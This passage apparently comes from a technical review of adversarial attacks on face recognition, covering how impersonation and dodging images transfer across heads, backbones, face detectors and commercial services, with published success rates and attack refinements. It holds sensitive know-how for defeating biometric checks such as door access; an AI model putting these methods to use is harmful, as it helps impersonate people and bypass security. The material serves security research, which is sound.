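*FACESEC*, a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, gives some evidence that label-level attacks can transfer well when the surrogate and target have the same classes. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked closed-set classifiers of 100 people through the softmax loss and open-set systems through the cosine distance. The surrogate classifiers had the same 100 classes as the targets. The table shows how often black-box dodging succeeded with small changes to the whole image and with digitally drawn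 eyeglass frames.

| Backbone | Change to the image | Closed-set, label-level | Open-set, embedding-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | whole image | 40% | 26% |
| VGGFace | eyeglass frames | 23% | 79% |
| FaceNet | whole image | 83% | 55% |
| FaceNet | eyeglass frames | 13% | 54% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable, and their results for glasses, stickers and face masks support this. However, their attacks that changed the whole image, which are closest to Zhong and Deng's set-up, succeeded more often against closed-set systems. Neither result isolates the effect of the objective, because the closed-set and open-set experiments used different photographs, training data and decision rules, and the success rates include mistakes the systems would have made without an attack.

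No one seems to have published a repeat of Zhong and Deng's comparison in 2025 or 2026. Recent work mostly treats the embedding as the natural target. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial attacks as exploiting weaknesses in the stage that extracts the embedding. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) compares two objectives, cosine distance and Euclidean distance, but both act on embeddings. A fair comparison of label-level and embedding-level attacks would use the same surrogate for both and choose targets who have classes in the surrogate's head. It would also give the label-level attack a logit loss and enough steps to finish.

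## Why does an attack on a shared backbone carry over to new heads?

If an attacker alters an image so that its embedding matches someone else's, a new head on the same backbone will usually make the same mistake as the old one, because each head receives only the embedding. How reliably this happens depends on how close the match is, which features the new head uses and whether the backbone has stayed the same.

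### Equal and nearly equal embeddings

Let F be the backbone and h any head, so that the system's answer to an image x is h(F(x)). Suppose an altered image has exactly the same embedding as a photograph of the target. Then

$$F(x^{\text{adv}}) = F(x^{\text{target}}) \;\Rightarrow\; h(F(x^{\text{adv}})) = h(F(x^{\text{target}}))$$

for every h, including heads that nobody had trained when the attacker made the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, call this their key insight. They state it for any layer of a network, since later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on.

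This holds even if the head does not recognise the target. If it misidentifies the target's real photograph, it gives the altered image the same wrong name. The argument covers only decisions based on the embedding alone, so an antispoofing check on the camera image could still reject the attacker.

Attackers rarely achieve an exact match, because they limit the changes to the pixels. A near match is often enough if the head's scores change gradually. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance:

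$$|h(u)-h(v)| \le L\,\|u-v\|.$$

For a linear score w · z + b, L is the length of w. If the altered image's embedding is at distance 0.5 from the target's and w has length 1, the two scores differ by at most 0.5. They differ by that much only if the gap between the embeddings is parallel to w. If the gap points in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the scores would typically differ by about 0.02.

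A classifier picks the person with the highest score, so the result depends on the target's lead over each other person. If the columns for two people have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length √2, and a distance of 0.5 between two embeddings can change the lead by at most 0.71. A head that gives the target a lead of 0.75 over everyone else on the target's photograph must therefore give the altered image the target's name too. A lead of 0.6 could be lost, although a change of the same size in a random direction would typically alter it by only about 0.03.

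### A second photograph of the target

At the office door, the attacker and the operator probably have different photographs of the employee. Suppose the altered image's embedding lies at distance 0.5 from that of the attacker's photograph, which gives a cosine of 1 − 0.5²/2 = 0.875, or an angle of 28.96 degrees. Suppose also that the attacker's photograph and the enrolled one have a cosine of 0.70, or an angle of 45.57 degrees. The angle between the altered image and the enrolled photograph is then at most the sum, 74.53 degrees, so their cosine is at least about 0.27.

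That minimum requires the two embeddings to differ from the attacker's copy in exactly opposite directions. Let p and q be the directions, as vectors of length 1, in which the altered image and the enrolled photograph deviate from the copy. The cosine between the two images is then

$$0.875 \times 0.70 + 0.484 \times 0.714\,(p\cdot q) \approx 0.613 + 0.346\,(p\cdot q),$$

where 0.484 and 0.714 are the sines of the two angles. If the deviations are unrelated, p · q is close to 0 in 512 dimensions, and the cosine is about 0.61. The attacker's unaltered copy of the employee's photograph would score 0.70, so the imperfect match costs the attacker little.

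Whether 0.61 is enough depends on the threshold. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* lists distance thresholds of 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62 for an ArcFace model, at false acceptance rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. If these are cosine distances (one minus the cosine), the system requires cosines above 0.24, 0.31 and 0.38. A cosine of 0.61 would pass all three, while the worst case of 0.27 would pass only the first. A cosine threshold of 0.65 would accept the real employee in this example and reject the altered image, but it would also reject employees whose photographs match less well.

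### Where the guarantee runs out

Dodging has no comparable guarantee, because although equal embeddings must lead to equal decisions, different embeddings can also lead to the same decision. Suppose a dodger alters an image until its cosine with one of their own photographs is 0, and the system has enrolled another photograph whose cosine with the first is 0.70. By the same formula, the altered image's cosine with the enrolled photograph is 0.714(p · q). This will usually be near 0, but it could be as high as 0.71, which is a match at a threshold of 0.45. At that threshold, the dodger is certain to escape only if the altered image's embedding is more than about 109 degrees from the first photograph's.

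A head may also ignore the direction in which the embedding has moved. The ten-person softmax head described earlier responds to at most nine directions, so an embedding of 512 numbers can move along the other 503 without changing any probability. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose image encoders. They removed the 192 directions that best separated people, or 256 for one encoder, and then trained linear classifiers to recognise objects from what remained. Three of the encoders kept between 93.5% and 100.7% of their original accuracy, and the fourth, which detects copied images, kept 83.3%. An attack confined to the removed directions would probably have little effect on most of these object classifiers.

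George and colleagues tested attacks that reconstruct a face from its embedding. They did not test attacks that alter the input image, nor did they apply the projection to face recognition encoders. Attacks on encoders that serve other facial tasks, such as the one in *FIDA* by Chen et al. (2026), therefore need separate tests.

### New classifiers built on VGG-Face

Sharif and colleagues built two new heads on VGG-Face but computed separate glasses for each. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that did not use the new head. They kept the first 15 of VGG-Face's 16 layers with weights and trained a new final layer to recognise 65 people outside VGG-Face's original classes. The resulting classifier was 98.55% accurate.

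The attacker in this experiment had VGG-Face and a photograph of the target, and knew which layers the developer had frozen, but did not have the new layer's weights or its training data. For each of 1,000 random pairs of people, the researchers altered the source image so that its output at layer 15 was close to the output for the target's photograph. They limited how much the image's visible structure changed, rather than how much each pixel value changed, and could not see the alterations when they inspected the images. The new classifier identified the altered image as the target in 92.6% of cases.

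The attack always worked when any wrong name counted as a success. For each source image, the researchers chose five photographs of other people and used the one whose embedding the altered image could get closest to. This version therefore also imitated another embedding, unlike a dodging attack, which only pushes an embedding away from its starting point.

The composition argument applies equally to earlier layers, but a close match is harder to achieve there. The attack succeeded in more than 88.4% of cases when it targeted layer 13 or later, and in about 1.2% when it targeted layer 10 or earlier. Wang and colleagues explain that early layers represent details such as lines and edges, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate.

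Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, tested many heads on the same backbone. They froze VGG-Face and trained 50 new classifiers for each group size of 5, 10 and 15 randomly chosen people, and one classifier for 20 people. Their attacker had no photographs of these people and so could not imitate their embeddings.

Each crafted image made one of the 4,096 numbers in VGG-Face's embedding extremely large and the rest close to zero. A linear head multiplies that number by a different weight for each person, so the person with the largest weight gets the highest score. If that score is far above the others, the softmax converts the gap into nearly 100% confidence. The table gives the share of crafted images that a classifier accepted, with more than 99% confidence, as one of the people it knew, and the average number of images the attacker needed to be accepted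 as every person at least once.

| People in the classifier | Accepted as someone | Images needed to cover everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.82% | 48 |
| 10 | 83.07% | 150 |
| 15 | 82.05% | 323 |
| 20 | 79.16% | 413 |

For comparison, ordinary photographs of other people reached this confidence 12.60% of the time. A deeper head gave little protection. With five people, the success rate was 87.82% for one new layer, 86.45% for two and 85.67% for three.

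These numbers measure an easier task than targeted impersonation, because the attacker can't choose whom to impersonate with a given image. The method also doesn't limit how much an image may change. Still, it shows how one frozen backbone can expose many independently trained heads to the same attack.

One kind of head, the extreme value machine, rejected every crafted image. It models the distribution of each person's embeddings. The largest number in VGG-Face's embedding averaged 23.86 for ordinary faces and never exceeded 47.22, whereas the attack's target was 1,000. When Rezaei and Liu lowered the target to 200, the attack on the usual softmax head succeeded only 0.27% of the time.

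This is consistent with the composition argument, because the crafted embeddings did not match those of any enrolled person, so different heads could treat them differently. Wang and colleagues' images would be harder for a head that models normal embeddings to reject, since their embeddings are close to those of real photographs. Face recognition backbones that scale embeddings to length 1 would remove the extreme values that Rezaei and Liu's attack relies on, though perhaps not the embedding's unusual direction.

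### Leaving the head out of the attack

*Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) measured how much an attacker loses by not using a classification head. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, so the results don't transfer directly to faces. The attack without a head averaged the embeddings of each class and used the distances to these averages in place of the head's scores. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, this attack reduced the target network's accuracy to 10.57%, about the same as random guessing, while an attack that used the surrogate's head reduced it to 11.01%. With changes of up to 4/255, the attack with the head did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 35.24%, compared with 37.64% for the attack without it.

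The surrogate and target networks in this experiment had the same architecture but were trained separately, so their backbones differed. Discarding the head barely weakened the attack, but the experiment did not test a new head on the same backbone.

The paper's label-blind attack comes closer to such a test. The attacker knows the feature extractor but not the new classifier's images, classes or number of classes. The attack uses the pretrained network's original head, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, and pushes each image towards one of the labels that this head ranks highly. On CIFAR-10, it raised the new classifier's error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised the error to 44.38%, about half as large an increase.

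It is also unclear whether the two networks shared a backbone. Abdelkader and colleagues describe the target as a frozen ResNet50 but say they computed the attack on "the same" pretrained ResNet18. If both descriptions are correct, the attack transferred between different backbones. If one is a mistake, the two networks may have shared a backbone.

Wang and colleagues had much less success when they attacked through a pretrained network's own head, with fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooling the new classifiers. They attribute this to the different decision boundaries of the old and new heads. They also searched for very small changes that crossed the old boundary, so their attack may have barely moved the embedding. The label-blind attack takes a fixed number of steps and can keep moving the embedding after the label has changed. A label-level attack can therefore carry over to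 a new head only if it moves the embedding far enough in a direction that the new head uses.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied this on a much larger scale, again without faces. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets built on the same backbone. Their backbone attack, which uses no head, adds a small random change to the image and then pushes the embedding away from its original position.

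This attack came close to white-box performance and transferred better than almost all the attacks computed on surrogate classifiers. The number of layers in the head mattered least of the factors that Arakelyan and colleagues varied. The attack isn't guaranteed to succeed, because it only moves the embedding away from its original position, but in practice it usually also disrupted the features that the heads needed. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that it beat a strong black-box attack, but this comparison is less informative because they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per image.

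### Fine-tuning changes the backbone

Developers sometimes retrain part or all of the backbone along with the new head. This is called fine-tuning, and it weakens the composition argument because the attacker has computed the image on the old backbone. Let F′ be the fine-tuned backbone, a the altered image and t the target's photograph. Then

$$\|F'(a)-F'(t)\| \le \|F'(a)-F(a)\| + \|F(a)-F(t)\| + \|F(t)-F'(t)\|.$$

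Suppose the two images' embeddings are 0.5 apart before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves each embedding by at most 0.1. The new distance is then at most 0.7, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.755. If fine-tuning can move each embedding by 0.5, the distance could rise to 1.5, and the images may no longer match.

Wang and colleagues tested classifiers with different numbers of frozen layers.

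| Task | Starting network | Frozen layers | Chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | none | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack was weaker where the developer had retrained more layers, but the tasks, perturbation limits and some of the starting networks also differed. A closer comparison used a tutorial for PyTorch, a neural network library, in which a classifier learns to tell ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with a frozen backbone and 87.4% with every layer fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hardly changed the weights because it was short and used a low learning rate. The attack is also easier with only two classes, because any misclassification produces the attacker's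 chosen answer.

Rezaei and Liu started from VGG-Face each time and varied how many layers they retrained. Retraining more layers made their attack less effective but also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. The attack still worked well enough that they don't consider this an effective defence. Yet in their 2019 survey, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, they describe changing the feature extractor considerably as the most effective protection. The two views are compatible because retraining many layers on a small dataset can still leave the embeddings largely unchanged.

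Wang and colleagues also made the change deliberately, by retraining their face classifier with a penalty that forced its output at layer 15 away from VGG-Face's. The attack's success rate at impersonating a chosen person fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, while the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 98.55% to 95.69%. The attack still caused a wrong answer of some kind 91.45% of the time, down from 100%. On the new backbone, an altered image may no longer resemble its target but still be far enough from its original position to cause a mistake.

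Developers with little data have reason to leave the backbone frozen. Fine-tuning all of VGG-Face on the 65 people, without the special penalty, gave only 75.85% accuracy. When Wang and colleagues reduced the training data from 90 to 50 images per person, unfreezing two more layers cut accuracy to 19.1%, compared with 97.69% for the frozen version. These developers may therefore be the most exposed to attacks on a public backbone.

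In their larger study, Arakelyan and colleagues found that retraining all the weights substantially weakened attacks computed on surrogate classifiers. Their backbone attack remained highly effective whether or not the developer had retrained the backbone. Fine-tuning seems to protect less well against attacks without a chosen target, which matches the results of the face experiment when any wrong answer counted as a success.

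### A recent test on ArcFace

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept a modern face recognition backbone fixed and compared the same altered images across several heads. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage* comes closest, but it studies a de-identification system, which replaces the face in an image with an invented one while preserving features such as pose and expression. In an unusual stage after the backbone, the system uses ArcFace embeddings to choose an invented identity that differs from the real one. If an attack changes the embedding, the system can misidentify the person, and the new face may still resemble them.

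The researchers altered images with ten methods, some resembling noise and others snow or fog. They ran the altered images through the de-identification system and checked whether six face recognition models still matched the output to the original person. At a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, the models matched 20.1% of the images on average when the attack used the system's own ArcFace backbone, compared with 0.2% without an attack. Attacks computed on other backbones reached at most 8.9%. At a stricter false acceptance rate of one in a hundred thousand, the match rate for the ArcFace attack fell to 7.3%.

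An embedding attack can therefore affect an image generator as well as a classifier or comparison rule, but far less reliably than the attacks on new VGG-Face heads. The two results are not directly comparable, because the attack on the generator succeeded only if the altered image changed the invented identity in a particular way and separate recognition models then matched the generated face.

ArcFace was also fine-tuned to give altered images nearly the same embeddings as clean ones, while keeping the clean embeddings close to their original positions. This reduced the average match rate from 20.1% to 12.0% with one set of training images and to 10.7% with another. Even though the attacker did not adapt to the new weights, the match rate stayed above half its original value.

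## Why do separately trained backbones fall for the same image, and how often?

The argument from composition applies only when two heads receive embeddings from the same backbone. Suppose an attacker alters an image until backbone A places it next to the target, but the door system uses backbone B, which was trained separately. The structure of the networks doesn't force B to place the image next to the target too. B will make the same mistake only if the two backbones have learned something similar.

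In published tests, between about 4% and nearly 100% of impersonation images succeeded against a backbone that the attacker had not used. The rate depends on how the two models differ and on how the attacker computes the image.

### Aligning two embedding spaces

Two backbones can give the same photograph very different numbers and still arrange faces in the same way, just as two maps of a city can show the same streets with north at different edges. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, tested this on ten pretrained face recognition models that differed in training data, architecture, training loss or some combination of these. For each pair of models A and B, they ran 11,856 images through both and computed the matrix M that minimises

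$$\sum_i \|M F_A(x_i) - F_B(x_i)\|^2.$$

To test the map, they embedded one set of face images with A and another with B, multiplied A's embeddings by M, and compared the two sets using the usual rule. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, this accepted 95% of matching pairs on average, compared with 96% when a single model embedded both sets. An unrestricted matrix can stretch and skew the space, so the researchers also fitted pure rotations, which preserve every distance and angle. With rotations, the comparison accepted 91% of matching pairs, and for many pairs of models a few hundred images were enough to find a good rotation.

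The match is less close at stricter thresholds, and some pairs of models failed there. One model, whose training used a random 10% of the identities at each step, performed well alone but mapped poorly onto three of the weaker models. Each comparison averaged all the images in a set, which probably hid some disagreement between the models.

If a rotation R mapped A's embeddings exactly onto B's, a face x would have the same cosine with any reference face o in both models:

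$$F_B(x)\cdot F_B(o) = F_A(x)^T R^T R\,F_A(o) = F_A(x)\cdot F_A(o).$$

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) rely on a similar idea in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*. They conjecture that, for some set of reference images, the same list of similarity scores describes nearly the same face in every well-trained model. To test this, they drew 10,000 random lists of scores and turned each into two pictures, using two recognition models and networks that generate a face from an embedding. They then compared the two pictures with a third recognition model. When the reference images were faces that shared an attribute such as gender, almost all the pairs fell within the match threshold. With randomly chosen faces, some pairs did, and with images of random pixels, hardly any did.

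Both studies support the idea of a shared arrangement of faces, but Kim and colleagues found that this alone isn't enough for reliable transfer. When they generated faces using only their own model, the faces made for some targets consistently failed on other systems. A conventional iterative attack had the same problem, and they eventually used similarity scores from the target system to overcome it.

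### Why aligned embeddings do not guarantee transfer

McNeely-White and colleagues fitted their maps to ordinary photographs. An adversarial image is a photograph plus a faint pattern that a camera would not normally produce, and two models can agree on every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to that pattern.

The condition for transfer follows from the gradients. Let J_A and J_B be the Jacobians of the two backbones at the attacker's photograph, and let d be a vector of length 1 that points the way A's embedding has to move. Leaving aside the sign operation, the attacker changes the pixels by a small step ηJ_Aᵀd. This moves A's embedding along d by η‖J_Aᵀd‖², which is never negative. If a rotation R aligns the two models on photographs, B's embedding has to move along Rd. The same pixel change moves it in that direction by

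$$\eta\,(J_B^T R\,d)\cdot(J_A^T d).$$

This product is large only if the two backbones respond to the same changes in the pixels.

Suppose three numbers describe an image. The first measures something that varies between real faces, and the other two measure faint patterns that never occur in ordinary photographs. Model A's output is the first number plus ten times the second, and model B's output is the first number plus ten times the third. The models agree on every ordinary photograph, but A's gradient is (1, 10, 0) and B's is (1, 0, 10). Adding A's gradient to these numbers raises A's output by 1 + 100 = 101 and B's by only 1. If B responded to the second number instead of the third, its output would also rise by 101.

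Transfer by faint noise therefore suggests that separately trained backbones share some fragile features, which are faint image patterns that strongly affect the embedding. Transfer also depends on how similarly the backbones arrange faces in embedding space, especially for impersonation. A shared fragile feature can move both embeddings, but they will move towards the same person only if the two models place that person in corresponding positions. Dodging requires less agreement between the models, because many directions lead away from a match.

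The overlap in features seems limited. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* measured how strongly each part of an intermediate layer affected the similarity score and overlaid the results on the face as heat maps. These highlighted different parts of the same face for different models. This is consistent with the alignment results because a person's forehead and mouth always appear together, so one model can rely mainly on the forehead and another on the mouth while both arrange people in the same way. But an attack that disrupts only the features the first model uses may not affect those the second uses. The comparison consists of a few heat maps with no numerical measure of overlap, so it can't show how much any two models share.

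### Hit rates between separately trained models

In 2020, Zhong and Deng measured how much transfer depends on a model's training data, training loss and architecture. For each property, they took four models that differed only in that property and used each in turn as the surrogate for the other three. They kept the 10,000 image pairs, the perturbation limit and the false acceptance rate from their comparison of label-level and embedding-level attacks.

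The basic iterative attack on the embedding transferred very unevenly between models. Images computed on a model trained with triplet loss fooled the ArcFace model 61.32% of the time, while images computed on the ArcFace model fooled the softmax model only 6.43% of the time. Among architectures, the lowest rate was 4.19%, from the lightweight MobileNet to the larger Inception-ResNet. Rates were much higher between ResNet-50 and SENet-50, which use similar building blocks, at 39.91% from ResNet-50 to SENet-50 and 52.13% the other way.

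Transfer can also depend heavily on which model is the surrogate. Images from the VGGFace2 model fooled the CASIA-WebFace model about two thirds of the time, but only 7.29% succeeded in the opposite direction. A shared arrangement of faces doesn't explain this difference, because a rotation from one model to the other works equally well in reverse. Each target's threshold and sensitivity to small changes could account for part of it. But the surrogate matters too, because against the same MS-Celeb-1M model, the VGGFace2 surrogate succeeded more than six times as often as the CASIA-WebFace surrogate.

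### How varying the surrogate helps

An attack can overfit to its surrogate, much as a network can overfit to its training data. It adjusts tens of thousands of pixel values to fit the surrogate's weights, including quirks that no other network shares. Zhong and Deng combined the basic attack with several remedies for this overfitting.

Momentum adds each new gradient to the sum of the earlier ones, so that a single unusual gradient has less influence on the direction:

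$$g_{n+1} = \mu g_n + \frac{\nabla J_n}{\|\nabla J_n\|}.$$

Here J_n is the loss at step n, and Zhong and Deng set μ to 1. Another remedy shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before computing each gradient. Their own addition, DFANet, applies dropout to the surrogate. At every step it sets a random share of the outputs of each convolutional layer to zero, about 10% for ResNet-50 and 2.5% for MobileNet. The attack then works on a slightly different network each time. If ω stands for the random choice of outputs to remove, the attack in effect lowers the average distance

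$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,\|F_\omega(x+\delta)-F_\omega(x_t)\|$$

over a family of related networks.

The table gives the hit rate of each combination, averaged over the twelve pairs of surrogate and target in each set of models.

| Attack | Different training data | Different losses | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 27.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| With momentum | 39.1% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
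| With dropout | 63.5% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
| With momentum and dropout | 85.2% | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| With momentum and varied inputs | 78.7% | 85.6% | 81.9% |
| With momentum, varied inputs and dropout | 88.3% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

With all three additions, the rates for individual pairs ranged from 64.00% to 99.68%. The rate from ArcFace to softmax rose from 6.43% to 82.59%, and the rate from MobileNet to Inception-ResNet rose from 4.19% to 64.80%. The low rates of the basic attack therefore came largely from how it searched for an image, and are not evidence that the models had little in common.

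A rough calculation shows why variation has such a large effect. Suppose each gradient has a part of length 1 that many models share and a part of length 3 that is specific to the surrogate. If the surrogate never changes and the gradient stays the same for 100 steps, the shared parts add up to 100 and the specific parts to 300. If random changes make the specific parts point in unrelated directions, they add up to only about 3 × √100 = 30, while the shared parts still add up to 100. In practice, the specific parts cancel less completely because dropout versions of one network share most of their weights.

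Zhong and Deng saw signs of this when they tracked the distance between the altered image and the target for 100 pairs. With the basic attack, the distance on the surrogate fell steadily. With dropout or varied inputs, the distance on the surrogate fluctuated and ended higher than with the basic attack, but the distance on three other models ended lower, meaning the attack transferred better.

Random variation takes many steps to have its full effect. The versions with varied inputs kept improving up to 1,500 steps, while extra steps helped the momentum version as little as they helped the basic attack. The dropout rate has to be moderate, because too little dropout leaves the networks at successive steps nearly identical, and too much leaves them unable to recognise faces, which makes their gradients useless.

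### Results on commercial services

An attacker can also compute the image on several surrogates at once. Zhong and Deng did this to attack Face++, the commercial service that Sharif and colleagues had attacked with repeated queries. They used groups of three ResNet-50 models trained on the same data with softmax, CosFace and ArcFace, and did not use the service's responses to improve the images. They calculated the hit rates from the similarity scores that Face++ returned and its thresholds for three false acceptance rates. The table shows the results with momentum, varied inputs and dropout.

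| Training data of the three surrogates | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 83.80% | 69.80% | 56.70% |
| VGGFace2 | 88.30% | 80.50% | 71.29% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 88.40% | 81.69% | 73.70% |

Dropout added only 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points here, probably because three surrogates already supply much of the variety. The threshold had a larger effect. Images from the MS-Celeb-1M models lost nearly 15 points between the most lenient and the strictest setting.

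Zhong and Deng altered 4,069 images from LFW and published the result as a test set, TALFW, so that others could test their systems. They report that accuracy fell severely on TALFW for four commercial services, from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. These results are from 2020, and the providers have probably replaced their models since.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon's face comparison service. They submitted one batch of 100 face images, used the returned scores to generate new faces, and reached a success rate of over 93% at the service's default threshold of 0.8. Up to 13.7% of the pairs scored above 0.99. This attack doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the target model, because it uses the target's own scores. The result shows that a current commercial service is vulnerable to generated faces, but it is little evidence of how well faint noise would transfer to that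 service.

### A printed mask and nine backbones

An attack with a physical object has to still work after printing, movement and changes of light, as well as a change of model. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, each pair of glasses was made for one wearer and one network. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, looked for a single pattern on a fabric face mask that would stop a system from recognising anyone who wore it.

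The attack computed the mask pattern from 500 photographs of 100 people. It used a three-dimensional model of each face to add the mask digitally, with random changes in position, contrast, brightness and noise. Using one or several surrogate models, it lowered the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the masked faces and their owners' enrolled embeddings. Averaging over people and conditions keeps the pattern from overfitting to one photograph, much as averaging over models keeps it from overfitting to one set of weights.

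Zolfi and colleagues report that the mask transferred to models they had not used to compute it. They tested it on ResNets of four depths trained with ArcFace, the same four depths trained with CosFace, and one ResNet-100 trained with MagFace. Each loss produces different backbone weights, so they were testing transfer between backbones even where the models nominally differed only in the head.

In a test with a video camera, the recognition system identified 3.34% of the people who wore the printed mask and at least 83.34% of those who wore each of the other masks. This result is for dodging on one system, not an average over the nine models. Masks also make recognition harder without any attack. On one ArcFace model, a plain blue mask reduced the average cosine with the wearer's enrolled embedding from 0.732 to 0.399. When enrolment also included masked photographs, the cosine with the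 blue mask was 0.547.

The computed pattern looked somewhat like the lower half of a human face, which may help it transfer, because any face recognition model has to respond to mouths and chins. But this resemblance does not seem to be enough. Zolfi and colleagues also made control masks from the lower halves of a real woman's and a real man's face, and no other mask in the camera test came close to the computed pattern's effect.

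### Transfer in recent studies

*Attention-aggregated Attack* tries to compensate for differences in the features that models use. As noise accumulates on an image, the surrogate's heat map shifts to other parts of the face. The method adds up the heat maps from several steps and uses the sum to decide which intermediate features to disrupt. The attack therefore covers parts of the face that the surrogate barely uses but another model might rely on.

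The researchers tested the method on three groups of four models, changing each pixel by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale over ten attack steps. The table gives the average success rate on models other than the surrogate when they combined the method with varied inputs, with the range over individual pairs in brackets.

| Difference between the models | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and loss | 57.7% (35.6–85.4%) | 81.3% (67.7–99.5%) |
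| Architecture only | 84.2% (57.8–98.8%) | 93.0% (83.1–98.6%) |
| Loss only | 87.3% (64.8–99.9%) | 99.2% (97.7–99.9%) |

Transfer was weakest when the models differed in both respects, which is the most likely situation for an attacker who knows nothing about the target. Zhong and Deng's tests, in which the models differed in only one respect, therefore probably overstate what such an attacker could achieve with a single surrogate. Dodging transferred better than impersonation in all three groups.

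The new method brought a modest gain. In the group with different architectures and losses, it averaged 57.7% for impersonation, compared with 52.1% for the momentum attack with varied inputs. If the main obstacle were that models use different parts of the face, the new method might have helped more, because it spreads the attack over the whole face. The heat maps may describe the differences too coarsely, or one surrogate may not contain enough information about the features that other models use.

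The amount of visible change mattered far more. The momentum attack, using images computed on a small face recognition network called MobileFace, succeeded at impersonation against a ResNet-50 model 82.33% of the time with changes of up to 8 and 42.57% with changes of up to 4. For dodging, the rate fell from 89.40% to 31.27%. Using several surrogates recovered part of the loss. At the smaller limit, the new method with varied inputs reached 47.83% for impersonation against MobileNetV2 with MobileFace alone, and 68.73% with three surrogates.

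The impersonation averages are lower than the 88% to 91% that Zhong and Deng's strongest attack reached in 2020. Zhong and Deng allowed slightly larger changes and up to 1,500 steps, and used different models, photographs and decision rules, so the lower averages don't mean attacks have become weaker. Adding random variation remains a standard approach. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists Diverse Parameters Augmentation, another attack from 2025, among the methods that use it.

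Attacks also often fail to transfer. In the 2026 de-identification study discussed earlier, attacks computed on other backbones led to fewer than half as many matches as attacks computed on the system's own backbone.

### The same backbone with a different crop

Most of these experiments start from pre-cropped faces. A deployed system finds and crops the face itself, and an attacker may not know how. A different crop gives the backbone a different input, so the guarantee for a shared backbone does not apply, even if the weights are identical.

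Croft and colleagues isolated this effect by using the same ArcFace model for the attack and for recognition and changing only the face detector that determined the crop. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks and tried every combination of seven detectors. At least 99% of the altered images escaped a match when the attack and recognition used the same detector, but as few as 22% did when the detectors differed.

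The embeddings moved much less when the crop changed. When the attacker and the recognition system both used MTCNN, a common face detector, one attack reduced the average cosine between an altered image and its original to −0.58. When the recognition system used Dlib instead, the cosine was 0.56. The attack still succeeded 96% of the time, because each system had its own threshold and the one for Dlib crops was evidently high. Croft and colleagues set the thresholds at a false acceptance rate of 5%, which is lenient, so more of the altered images would have escaped a match at a stricter setting.

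Attacks generally transferred better between detectors that drew similar boxes, although for one detector the overlap between boxes explained only 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened. The method used to shrink the crop to the backbone's input size made little difference. One attack failed when the researchers computed it with the crudest resizing method, regardless of which method the recognition system used.

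The noise can also disturb the detector. When Croft and colleagues reran MTCNN on the altered images, its boxes overlapped with the originals by 93% to 94%. That small shift weakened the attack that had reached −0.58, raising its average cosine to −0.30. Even an attacker who knows both the detector and the backbone can lose part of the effect.

Random variation also helps here. Croft and colleagues computed each step over nine versions of the image, with crops from five detectors and four kinds of resizing. For the attack that had reached −0.58, success rose from 66% to 90% when the recognition system used a detector from the OpenCV library. With MTCNN on both sides, the cosine rose to −0.17, although every image still avoided a match. As with dropout, the attack became weaker under the conditions the attacker computed it for and stronger under others. All the photographs were already aligned,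 so a system with its own alignment step might reduce the attack's success further.

### Why protective cloaks fail against other models

Some people use embedding attacks to protect their privacy. Fawkes and LowKey add faint noise, often called a cloak, to photographs before their owner posts them online. If a company collects these photographs for a face recognition gallery, their embeddings should lie far from the person's true position, so a later, unaltered photograph of the person should fail to match. The altered image is in the gallery here, whereas in the attacks on the office door it is in front of the camera.

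The cloak has to transfer, because its owner doesn't know which backbone the company will use. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, using photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial they cloaked all of one person's gallery photographs, and the system matched each clean test photograph to the gallery photograph with the nearest embedding. They repeated this with 20 people and measured how often the system named the wrong person.

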